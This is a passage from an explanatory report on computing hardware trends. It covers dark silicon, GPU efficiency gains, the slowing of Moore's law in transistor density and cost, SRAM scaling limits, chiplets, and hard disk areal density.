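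For each generation, the researchers tried 800 chip designs on 12 highly parallel test programs. In the simplest designs, they added identical cores until the chip reached its area or power limit, or until more cores no longer improved performance. They took the limits, 111 square millimetres for the cores and 125 watts, from a four-core Intel chip from 2008.

Under the conservative forecast, according to a slide by Karthikeyan Sankaralingam, one of the researchers, a core would shrink 32-fold between 45 and 8 nanometres, use 4.5 times less power and run 1.3 times faster. Filling the area of the original core with these smaller cores and running them all would therefore take about seven times as much power as at 45 nanometres.

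Under the optimistic roadmap, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8. The test programs would run on average 7.9 times faster by 2024, compared with 32 times faster if performance had doubled in each of five generations. The second speedup is about four times the first, and the "nearly 24-fold gap" the paper describes is the difference between them. Under the conservative forecasts, the 2013 version of the paper gives a speedup of only 3.7 times over ten years, or 14 percent a year.

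The shortfall came more from a lack of parallel work in the programs than from the power limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still ran no more than 10 times faster. In one optimistic case the best design had 442 cores, but 35 cores gave 90 percent of its speedup. Only programs more than 99 percent parallel would keep gaining from extra cores.

The conservative forecasts proved more accurate for clock speed. The optimistic roadmap implied that successors to the 3.2-gigahertz baseline chip would run at about 12 gigahertz by 2024, while the conservative one implied about 4.3. Intel's fastest chip of 2024 reached 6.2 gigahertz. Desktop chips also had far fewer than the hundreds of cores that many researchers had expected, although some server chips came close, with 192 cores by 2024.

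The dark fraction is harder to check, because designers rarely leave part of a chip permanently off. Hill and Marty describe chips that move power around instead, running one core faster while the others are idle and switching on specialised circuits only for the task they were built for. The researchers had also doubted that anyone would want half-dark chips, and thought smaller chips more likely.

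Two of the study's assumptions did not last. Chipmakers built chips that used far more than 125 watts, and the most important new workload was much more parallel than most of the test programs. The 2013 paper had listed possible solutions, including specialised hardware and calculations that tolerate small errors, and makers of graphics processors used both.

### Why neural networks suited graphics processors

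A graphics processor, or GPU, was originally a chip for drawing images. The colour of one pixel rarely depends on that of another, so a GPU has many simple cores and applies each instruction to many pieces of data at once. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), in 2006 Nvidia replaced the separate circuits for different drawing steps with uniform cores that could also do other calculations.

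Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices comes from multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding up the results. No entry in the product depends on any other, so thousands of cores can compute entries at the same time. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, for example, produces about 17 million entries, each of which requires 4,096 multiplications.

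Matrix multiplication also needs relatively few fetches from memory, because each number in the two original matrices is used in 4,096 multiplications. A chip that keeps these numbers nearby can do a lot of arithmetic for each one it fetches.

Amdahl's law still applies to neural networks, because each layer needs the results of the one before, so the layers have to run in order. But a wider network has more parallel work in every layer. This is the case Rattner described, where the problem grows with the machine. Developers already wanted larger networks, so they had a use for the extra cores.

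GPUs faced the same power limit, but their designers found ways to do more arithmetic with each watt. Besides the arithmetic itself, a processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and to fetch its data. *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist (Dally, 2024), gives this overhead as about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 for one multiply-and-add. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead. A general-purpose processor can't save as much this way, because its next instruction is often different from the last.

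### Where the gains came from, and which can be repeated

Dally compares Nvidia's K20X, from 2012, with its B200, from 2024. Peak speed at running trained networks rose 5,000-fold, from about 4 trillion operations a second to 20,000 trillion. Dally's breakdown accounts for nearly all of this increase.

| Source of the gain | Approximate factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
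| Instructions for small matrix operations | 12.5 |
| Newer manufacturing processes, from 28 nanometres to "4" | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 |
| More silicon per chip | 2 |

Shorter number formats gave the largest gain but have the least room for further improvement. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so going from 32 bits to 8 gave a gain of about 16 times, and going to 4 bits doubled that. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors surprisingly well. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep getting shorter.

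Matrix instructions also provide a mostly one-time gain. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, Tensor Cores, in 2017. By Dally's figures, overhead is now only 16 to 22 percent of the energy spent on arithmetic, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by at most a factor of about 1.2.

Skipping zeros works only when the network has enough of them in the right pattern. Nvidia's hardware requires two zeros in every group of four numbers.

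A single piece of silicon, or die, can't be larger than the area that the manufacturing equipment prints at once. Nvidia's dies were already close to that limit before the B200, which joins two dies of the largest possible size. Adding a third or fourth would make the chip faster again, but it would also raise the cost and power use, so performance per dollar would improve much less than speed.

Manufacturers will also keep introducing new processes, though the move from 28 nanometres to "4" contributed only a factor of 3 in Dally's breakdown. That figure probably understates their importance, because smaller transistors also made room for the matrix units. But design can matter more than the process. *Defying Moore* reports that specialised chips made on an older 12-nanometre process can outperform 7- and 5-nanometre technology on neural network tasks.

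NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) has an earlier version of the breakdown, which ends one chip generation sooner, at a 1,000-fold gain. The later version adds a fivefold increase. Halving the number of bits per value contributed a factor of 2, the second die another 2, and the newer process only about 1.2.

Dally nevertheless expects hardware to become another ten times more efficient through better use of sparsity, better number formats and less data movement, and expects a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient networks. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that forecast. Reducing data movement is the most convincing of these sources, since number formats have little room left to improve.

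Dally's breakdown of peak speed leaves out memory, which is a separate constraint. In 2016 Nvidia's data centre chips began to use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, and their highest memory bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second in one generation. HBM has kept improving, but according to *Data Insights*, a series on AI trends by the research organisation Epoch AI, the supply of HBM and of the packaging that connects it to the processor limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not.

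### Growth rates of Nvidia's chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, and separately to the fastest one of each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year, all GPUs | Growth per year, fastest GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 68.7% |
| 64-bit arithmetic (chips with many 64-bit units) | 40.1% | 41.2% |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 29.6% |
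| Launch price | 14.8% | 22.7% |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 8.6% |

Speed doubles every 1.43 years at 62.3 percent annual growth, faster than transistor counts under Moore's law. The trend includes a one-time gain from moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, because the early chips had no 16-bit hardware and the researchers used their 32-bit speeds instead. It excludes gains from the later moves to 8 and 4 bits, which Nvidia includes in its own figures for "Huang's law". IEEE Spectrum coined that name after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*. One version of the law implies growth of 138 percent a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues regard as an overestimate.

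Ten years of growth at the rates for all GPUs would multiply arithmetic speed by about 127 and memory bandwidth by about 8. A chip would then have to do about 16 times as much arithmetic on each byte it fetches to keep its cores busy. Matrix multiplication can often do this, but many other programs can't. The study uses peak speeds from specifications, so it doesn't show how much faster real programs became.

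The fastest chips also gave off much more heat. Nvidia raised their rated power from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, whereas Intel had decided in 2004 that it could not keep raising the power of desktop chips. Data centre customers will pay for the cooling if the chips bring in enough revenue.

The speed of Nvidia's top chips at 64-bit arithmetic, which some scientific users need, peaked in 2022 and then fell as the company gave chip space to the shorter number formats used in AI. AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

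Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the overall rates of improvement will last, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions such as shorter number formats and multi-die chips.

Buyers care more about performance per dollar, which grew more slowly because prices rose. For 16-bit arithmetic, it increased 40.8 percent a year across the study's GPUs, although the study has launch prices for only about two thirds of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, covers the chips customers bought in each quarter, including those from other makers. There, performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

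The rate is similar over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times faster, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, and some of Google's AI chips offer more performance per dollar. Stronger competition could therefore keep lowering the cost of computation for a time even if chips improved more slowly.

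## Transistor density and cost: the slowing of Moore's law

Chipmakers could add cores and matrix units only because they kept fitting more transistors on each chip. Moore's law describes that growth, but it began as a claim about cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible.

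### The cheapest number of components

Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, described two opposing effects of putting more components on a chip. Every chip needs a package, and the cost of that package is spread over more components. But the chip is also more likely to contain a faulty component, and then the manufacturer has to throw the whole chip away.

Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and package, however many components it has, and each component has a 2 percent chance of failing.

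| Components per chip | Chips that work | Cost per component on a working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 50 | 36% | $0.55 |
| 200 | 1.8% | $2.84 |

In this simplified model, the cost per component is lowest when the number of components is about one divided by the failure rate, or 50. For that number to reach 65,000, the failure rate would have to fall to about 1 in 65,000. So Moore's forecast depended on cleaner and more accurate manufacturing as well as smaller components.

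In 1962, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about ten components, as Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech*. By 1965 the minimum was at 50. He expected it to reach 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. That meant doubling every year for ten years. He had very little data. Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real points on the graph, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. But Moore also checked that the forecast was feasible. At the line widths already in use, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, so he thought reaching that number would take only engineering effort.

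Over the next ten years, the number of components per chip doubled about every year, as Moore had predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", which included wasting less of the chip on wiring and on gaps between components.

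Cleverness in design had contributed the most, but the latest memory chips had so little wasted space that Moore expected at most another fourfold gain from it. If chips kept growing and lines kept shrinking at their earlier rates, those two changes alone would double the number of components every 1.7 years. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, and this is the version people now call Moore's law.

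### Three quantities under one name

People use "Moore's law" for the number of transistors on a chip, for their density and for their cost. Two equations connect these quantities:

transistors per chip = density × chip area

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit of area ÷ density

The second is a form of the equation that Flamm (2017) uses in *Measuring Moore's Law* to analyse the industry's costs. For decades each new node halved the area of a transistor. Processing a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, cost more at each node, but occasional moves to larger wafers brought the cost per square centimetre back down. Averaged over long periods, that cost rose only slowly.

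If the cost per unit of area stays constant, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. New nodes, each of which halved the area, arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s, so the cost fell about 21 percent a year. They then began to arrive every two years, which increased the annual decline to almost 30 percent.

The faster pace required lenses, chemicals, design software and factory equipment to be ready at the same time, and from the early 1990s an industry roadmap set the dates. Moore's law was therefore partly a plan. Brooks describes how every memory-chip maker knew when customers would expect the next size, and so how fast it had to work to avoid falling behind. According to Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the roadmap lasted 25 years and ended about ten years ago because it had become "too hard".

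Wafers also stopped getting larger. The industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers around 2002 and expected 450-millimetre ones at the 22-nanometre node, but Intel adopted that node in 2012 without them. By Intel's index, its processing cost per unit of area was 2.5 times higher in 2014 than in 2002. From then on, transistors could keep getting cheaper only if density rose faster than that cost.

### Printing finer lines

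Chipmakers print circuits with light. They coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it from a mask, wash away part of the film and etch the material underneath. The pattern blurs slightly, so lines that are too close together merge. In a single exposure, the closest that parallel lines can repeat is

*λ* ÷ (2 × *NA*)

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles from which the lens gathers it. For years the industry's best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71 nanometres. Chips passed that limit long ago. At N5, a node that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2020, the finest wires repeat every 28 nanometres.

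Engineers got past the limit with multiple patterning. In the simplest version, one exposure prints every second line and another prints the lines in between. A more elaborate method coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Doing this twice gives four. Each repetition adds steps, which raise the cost and the chance of a defect or misalignment.

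Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the 0.33 aperture of the first production machines, the same formula gives a limit of about 20 nanometres, so one exposure can replace several. But an EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

EUV removed the need for multiple patterning only briefly. N3B, the first version of TSMC's next node after N5, needed two EUV exposures for some layers and used EUV on about 25 layers, almost twice as many as N5. It was expensive, and too few of its chips worked. According to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), TSMC then designed N3E, which has slightly wider spacing and 19 EUV layers, and needs only one exposure for each of them. Most customers chose N3E over N3B.

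### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel tried to go one node further without EUV. It had introduced a new process every two years from 1999 to 2011, going from 180 nanometres to 22. The 14-nanometre process followed in 2014, a year behind that schedule. Intel planned to ship the first 10-nanometre chips in the second half of 2016.

Intel planned to increase density 2.7-fold in one step at 10 nm. An Intel executive quoted by MacSurfer later explained that doing this without EUV meant relying on quadruple patterning, which was complex and slow. Shilov (2018) reports in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* that some features needed as many as six exposures.

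In July 2015 Intel postponed mass production of 10-nanometre chips to the second half of 2017. It filled the gap with two improved versions of its 14-nanometre process. Intel shipped small numbers of the new chips in early 2018, but too many were defective, and that April it announced a further delay to 2019. According to DV Hardware, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told analysts that the trouble came from the lack of EUV and from defects caused by multiple patterning. A year later Intel (2019) reported that it was increasing 10-nanometre production.

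Intel's 10-nanometre process came five years after its 14-nanometre process. A 2.7-fold increase in density over five years is a doubling every three and a half years, so even a fully successful 10-nanometre process left Intel well behind its old pace.

Intel's delay came from setting a harder target than it could manufacture, not from a physical limit of lithography. Competitors reached a similar density at about the same time. Electronic Design noted in 2018 that TSMC had announced volume production at 7 nanometres, a node roughly as dense as Intel's 10, and TSMC's first version also did not use EUV. Anyone who had followed only Intel, long the industry's leader, would have mistaken one company's problem for a halt in the whole technology.

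The wider industry slowed too, though less abruptly. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that new processes arrive 24 to 36 months apart, up from 18 to 24, and that the most advanced chips may need 1,000 or more manufacturing steps.

### Fins and nanosheets

Printing smaller transistors is of little use if their gates lose control of the current. Dennard's remedies included thinning the gate's insulator and lowering the voltage, but by the mid-2000s chipmakers could not take either much further.

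Chipmakers changed the transistor's shape. In the older planar transistor, the gate lies on top of a flat channel and controls it from only one side. In a fin transistor, or finFET, the channel is a thin vertical wall of silicon, and the gate covers its top and both sides. No part of the channel is far from the gate, so the gate can switch the channel off even when it is short. A taller fin also carries more current without taking up more area on the chip.

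At the newest nodes, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets with the gate wrapped around each one. Samsung began shipping these gate-all-around transistors in 2022. TSMC uses them in N2, which has been in volume production since late 2025, and Intel uses them in its comparable 18A process. LaPedus describes them as better than fin-based transistors but harder and more expensive to make.

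As transistors shrink, the wires between them become the larger problem. Martins and Kobylinska explain in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* that a narrower copper wire has disproportionately more resistance, because a protective lining takes up more of its width and electrons scatter off its surfaces. Signal and power wires also have to share limited space in the same layers. Intel's 18A process moves the power wires to the back of the chip, and TSMC planned to do the same with its A16 node in the last quarter of 2026. This makes cooling harder. A simulation by the research institute IMEC found that parts of such a chip could run up to 14°C hotter, because the thinned silicon spreads heat poorly.

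### Density from N7 to N2

Node names are a poor measure of progress because, since about the 22- and 28-nanometre generation, the number in the name has not matched the size of anything on the chip. Density figures are more useful, although they depend on what the chip contains. For the step from N5 to N3E, the mixed-chip figure in the table is for a chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits by area. For N2, it is TSMC's own figure for a whole chip.

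| TSMC nodes | Newer node in volume production | Gain in logic density | Gain for a mixed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | 1.84× announced, about 1.52× measured | – |
| N5 to N3E | 2023 | about 1.56× at best | about 1.3× |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | – | more than 1.15× |

Patel and Ahmad accuse TSMC of lying about N5, because the measured gain was far below the announced one. Their figure of 1.56 for N3E comes from a processor core built with the densest of several layouts.

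The figures of 1.56 and 1.3 differ because different parts of a chip shrink by different amounts. Suppose a chip's area is 50 percent logic, 20 percent analog circuits and 30 percent memory, and that logic becomes 1.6 times denser, analog circuits 1.1 times, and memory no denser. The new chip then needs about 79 percent of the old area (0.5/1.6 + 0.2/1.1 + 0.3), which makes it about 1.26 times denser. By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, if the memory and analog circuits did not shrink at all, even infinitely small logic would only double the density.

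Over the five and a half years from N5 to N2, a mixed chip became about 1.5 times denser (1.3 × 1.15), or about 7.5 percent denser each year. That is less than a fifth of the earlier rate of 41 percent a year, which doubled density every two years. Logic density alone grew faster, by roughly 14 percent a year between N5 and N3E, or about a third of the earlier rate.

Much of the remaining gain comes from something like Moore's "cleverness". At N3B the distance from one gate to the next fell from 51 nanometres to 45, or 12 percent, compared with 30 percent at a traditional node. Designers made up the difference mainly by making cells, the standard blocks of logic, shorter, with finer wiring and fewer fins. *The pace of progress 4 years later* reports that the current industry roadmap partly attributes its slower progress on spacing to such design changes and to advanced packaging. Moore's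 reason in 1975 for expecting cleverness to run out applies again, because a cell needs at least one fin and some wiring.

TSMC's N2 process has a logic density of about 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's comparable process. These figures come from the analysis firm TechInsights, and Martins and Kobylinska warn that they can only partly be compared. TSMC has announced A16, A14, A13 and A12 for the years up to 2029, and Martins and Kobylinska describe most of the gains as incremental. In August 2026 Samsung postponed its 1.4-nanometre process from 2027 to 2029.

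### Why on-chip memory stopped first

The caches on a processor are made of SRAM (static random-access memory), which is fast but takes up a lot of space. Each bit needs a cell of six transistors. Four of them store the bit by keeping one another switched on or off, and the other two connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing.

| TSMC node | Area of the densest SRAM cell |
|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 square micrometres |
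| N3B | 0.0199 square micrometres |
| N3E | 0.021 square micrometres |
| N2 | 0.021 square micrometres |

N3B's SRAM cell was 5 percent smaller than N5's, but TSMC returned to the N5 size for N3E because of N3B's manufacturing problems. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) called the lack of progress catastrophic. Early press reports gave N2 a smaller cell, but TSMC's 2025 paper gives 0.021 square micrometers, the same as N5, according to the summary on TSMC's *Memory* page. Intel's densest cell at 18A is also that size.

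The SRAM cell is hard to shrink because its transistors have to be balanced against one another. The connecting transistors must be weak enough not to flip a bit when the processor reads it, but strong enough to overpower the transistors that hold the old value when it writes a new one. In a finFET, designers can adjust a transistor's strength only by adding or removing whole fins. The densest SRAM cells already had one fin per transistor, so designers could not make them shorter by removing fins, as they had with logic cells.

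Small transistors also vary more from one to the next. A slight imbalance between transistors that hardly matters in a logic circuit will make some of a cache's millions of cells fail. Designers can compensate by raising the voltage, which uses more power, or by adding circuits around the cells, which takes up space.

Gate-all-around transistors help with the balance because designers can make the sheets any width. At N2 they also pass much more current when on, relative to what they leak when off, so 512 cells can share a wire that previously could serve only 256. Each block of memory therefore needs fewer supporting circuits, and overall SRAM density rose by 10 percent even though the cell stayed the same size.

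The cell has stayed at 0.021 square micrometres for more than five years. Burg and Ausubel found that chip density had earlier stayed flat for periods of at least three years before growing again, so this may just be a long pause. WikiChip Fuse mentions research designs that are about twice as dense, for nodes beyond 2 nanometres.

Memory takes up a growing share of each chip. WikiChip Fuse gives the example of a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM, a type of memory. At TSMC's older N16 node, the chip would measure 255 square millimetres and memory would fill 17.6 percent of it. At N5, the chip would shrink to 56 square millimetres and memory would fill 22.5 percent. At N3, the chip would shrink to 44 square millimetres, but the memory would be no smaller than at N5 and would fill almost 30 percent.

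### What a transistor costs

The move from N5 to N3E shows that a denser chip is not necessarily cheaper. Patel and Ahmad estimate that an N3E wafer costs about 35 percent more than an N5 wafer, so the cost per transistor falls only if density rises by more than that.

| | Traditional node | N3E, densest layout | N3E, typical chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer cost | × 1.00 | × 1.35 | × 1.35 |
| Transistors per wafer | × 2.00 | × 1.56 | × 1.30 |
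| Cost per transistor | × 0.50 | × 0.87 | × 1.04 |

With the densest layout, the cost per transistor falls by 13 percent, which Patel and Ahmad call the weakest improvement for a major process in more than 50 years. For a typical chip, the cost per transistor rises by 4 percent. Even the 13 percent drop averages only about 4 percent a year over the time between the two nodes, compared with 20 to 30 percent in the past.

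By several accounts, the cost per transistor had stopped falling long before N3E. According to figures that Milind Shah of Google presented at an industry conference, 100 million transistors have cost at least as much at later nodes as they did at 28 nanometres, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. Tom's Hardware reports that Zvi Or-Bach had reached the same conclusion in 2014. Or-Bach runs a company that sells an alternative, stacking circuits in three dimensions, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion that Google does not share.

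Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom design chips and pay foundries such as TSMC to make them. According to Flamm, all four publicly reported at the time that their costs were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre node for graphics processors and stayed at 28 nanometres for five years. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry business conceded that transistors cost more at 14 nanometres and would keep getting more expensive.

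By Intel's account, the cost per transistor was falling fastest just when foundry customers said it had stopped falling. In an index that Intel showed investors in 2015, the cost fell 14 to 18 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, and then 22 percent a year up to the 14-nanometre process in 2014.

Flamm questions Intel's numbers. They show the area per transistor shrinking by exactly 38 percent at each of five consecutive nodes, which looks more like a trend line than averages from real factories. Intel also had a reason to reassure its investors. But its costs may still have differed from those of foundry customers, who pay the foundry's profit margin as well as its costs.

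Estimates also differ in whether they include the cost of designing a chip. One study that Flamm cites put that cost at under $30 million for an advanced chip in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. A design cost of $270 million adds $2.70 per chip if a company makes 100 million phone chips, but $270 per chip if it makes a million specialised ones, which can easily outweigh any saving in manufacturing. So a new node might make transistors cheaper for Apple but more expensive for a small company.

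Estimates for the newest nodes differ on whether the cost per transistor is falling slowly, staying flat or rising, but none shows it falling nearly as fast as it once did. Customers still buy these nodes for other reasons, such as lower power use, which matters a great deal in a phone or a data centre. According to TSMC, N2 chips use 25 to 30 percent less power than N3E chips at the same speed.

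### More researchers for each doubling

Chipmakers also had to do far more research to keep the trend going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) adds up the research spending of Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other chipmakers and equipment suppliers. It then divides each year's total by the average pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have employed. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years, while the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8 percent a year.

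The factor depends on which spending counts as research on Moore's law. Chip companies also fund product design and work on making chips faster or more efficient, some of which has little to do with fitting in more transistors. With the narrowest definition Bloom and colleagues tried, research effort still rose 8-fold. They also considered that researchers may partly duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. Even if duplication halved the growth rate of effective research effort, that effort would have risen more than fourfold. If Moore's law slowed before 2014, progress per researcher fell more steeply than they calculated.

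### Larger, stacked and divided chips

Growth in the number of transistors per chip has slowed less than improvements in density or cost. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, lists 2,300 transistors for Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971. Doubling that every two years gives about 440 billion by 2026. The largest processors now have more than 200 billion, about one doubling behind after 55 years.

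Individual record chips are a poor guide to other chips, however. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, plotted the geometric mean of transistors per processor for each year from 1975 to 2025 and compared the trend with a doubling every two years (Koomey, 2026, *What's next for computing?*). He concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing". The data come from a joint project with MIT, which released the database in November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

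*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of processors listed on Wikipedia, gives a less definite answer. It finds a doubling every 2.12 years since 1970. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 in the later half, but the difference was not statistically significant. Later processors also varied much more in size, which makes a change in the trend harder to detect. Koomey's database is the better source because it was built for this purpose, but both analyses suggest a slowdown milder than the one in density.

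Transistor counts can rise without denser transistors if chips get bigger. Manufacturers can join dies in one package, as Nvidia did with the B200, or stack them. In 2022 AMD began bonding a separate piece of SRAM on top of some processors, which adds cache without making the processor wider.

Dividing a chip into smaller dies, called chiplets, also lets designers choose a different node for each part. Logic still gains from N3E or N2, while SRAM and analog circuits gain little and can stay on a cheaper process. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so a smaller share is discarded. However, according to Tom's Hardware, chiplet designs use more power, are harder to engineer and need expensive packaging that is often in short supply.

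Die stacking and chiplets keep increasing the number of transistors in a package, and their supporters reasonably regard this as a continuation of Moore's law. But a second layer of silicon needs its own wafer and manufacturing steps. If two stacked dies cost twice as much as one, the price per transistor stays the same. Chiplets can reduce the average cost by wasting less silicon and using older nodes, but a design can make that saving only once.

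Building upwards can sometimes cut costs, as it has for flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. According to Flamm, the manufacturer Micron decided not to shrink its flash cells below 16 nanometres because stacking them vertically with existing processes was cheaper. Flash makers deposit many layers and then etch holes through all of them together, so they don't have to repeat the expensive printing steps for every layer. This is much harder with a logic chip, because each layer has a different, irregular pattern.

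Researchers are nevertheless trying to build logic upwards. In June 2026 IBM presented a prototype with a "nanostack" design that doubles transistor density, according to a summary by Newsroom America. *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips* (Killian, 2026) describes it as a possible way to keep scaling. Doubling the density would lower the cost per transistor only if a working chip of the same size cost less than twice as much.

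## Hard disk storage density

Hard disks store bits magnetically, so their storage density doesn't depend on transistor size. It still grew about as steadily as chip density for half a century, and faster for a few years around 2000. After about 2010, growth fell to roughly a fifth of its usual rate.

### Kryder's law and the rates of growth

The usual measure of storage density is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk surface. IBM's first disk drive, introduced in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch, and by 2005 drives stored 100 billion. That year, Walter interviewed Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate, for *Kryder's Law*, and the trend of rising density has been called Kryder's law since.

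Kryder's law, like Moore's law, describes a trend over time, and sources state it differently. The Register (2014) has density more than doubling every two years. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months, but adds that drives were improving far more slowly than that. The faster rate fits only the few years of fastest growth.

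| Period | Growth in areal density per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to about 1991 | about 40% | 2 years |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 60%, rising to 100% | 18 months, then 1 year |
| 2003 to 2011 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2012 to 2025 | 8.5% | 8.5 years |

The first two rows come from *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (Plumer, van Ek and Cain, 2012). The other two come from IBM, which sells tape storage that competes with disks. *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn) covers 2003 to 2011, and *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) covers the years since. If density had kept growing at 39 percent a year after 2012, the best disks of 2025 would have been about 25 times denser than they were.

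Part of the rapid growth around 2000 came from better sensors. Smaller bits produce weaker magnetic fields, and from the late 1990s drives detected them using a newly discovered effect, giant magnetoresistance. Plumer and colleagues attribute more of the growth to improvements in the write heads and, above all, in the magnetic film.

### Why a bit needs many grains

A drive contains one or more spinning platters, each coated on both sides with a magnetic film 15 to 20 nanometres thick. The film consists of tiny crystals, called grains, separated by non-magnetic material. Each grain is a magnet that can point in either of two opposite directions. To write a bit, a head just above the surface applies a magnetic field that makes a group of neighbouring grains point the same way. To read the data, a sensor detects where the direction changes.

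The write head can't magnetize grains individually, and the grains differ in size and position, so the border between two bits is jagged. These irregularities largely average out in a bit with many grains. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of grains per bit, so cutting a bit from 100 grains to 25 halves the ratio.

In *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, a set of Seagate slides, Trantham (2026) gives the size of a bit as 803 by 80 nanometres at 10 billion bits per square inch and 51 by 13 nanometres at a trillion. Plumer and colleagues put the typical magnetic grain at about 9 nanometres across, so the larger bit would contain about 800 grains and the smaller one about 8.

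Engineers therefore had to make grains smaller as well as use fewer per bit. According to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014), the number of grains per bit fell from thousands in early drives to about 20, close to the minimum a drive could read reliably.

### The three-way conflict

Small grains have trouble holding their direction. Turning a grain around means pushing its magnetisation over an energy barrier of roughly *K* × *V*, where *V* is the grain's volume and *K*, the anisotropy, measures how strongly each unit of the material resists being turned. Heat supplies energy at random, in amounts of around *kT*. Sooner or later a grain gets enough to flip on its own, after an average time of

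*τ* = exp(*KV*/*kT*) ÷ *f*₀

where *f*₀, the rate at which heat "tries" to flip the grain, is between a billion and a trillion times a second. The leakage formula for transistors also depends exponentially on a barrier divided by *kT*, and the consequences are similar.

| *KV*/*kT* | Average time to flip, *f*₀ = 10⁹ | Average time to flip, *f*₀ = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years | 3.6 million years |
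| 50 | 164,000 years | 164 years |
| 40 | 7.5 years | 2.7 days |
| 30 | 3 hours | 11 seconds |

Plumer and colleagues estimate that the ratio has to stay above about 60 at a drive's working temperature of 340 kelvin (67°C). A drive only has to keep data for about ten years, but its average grain has to be stable for millions. This is because a modern drive stores hundreds of trillions of bits, and some grains are much smaller than average. If the average grain has a ratio of 60, a grain with half that volume has a ratio of 30.

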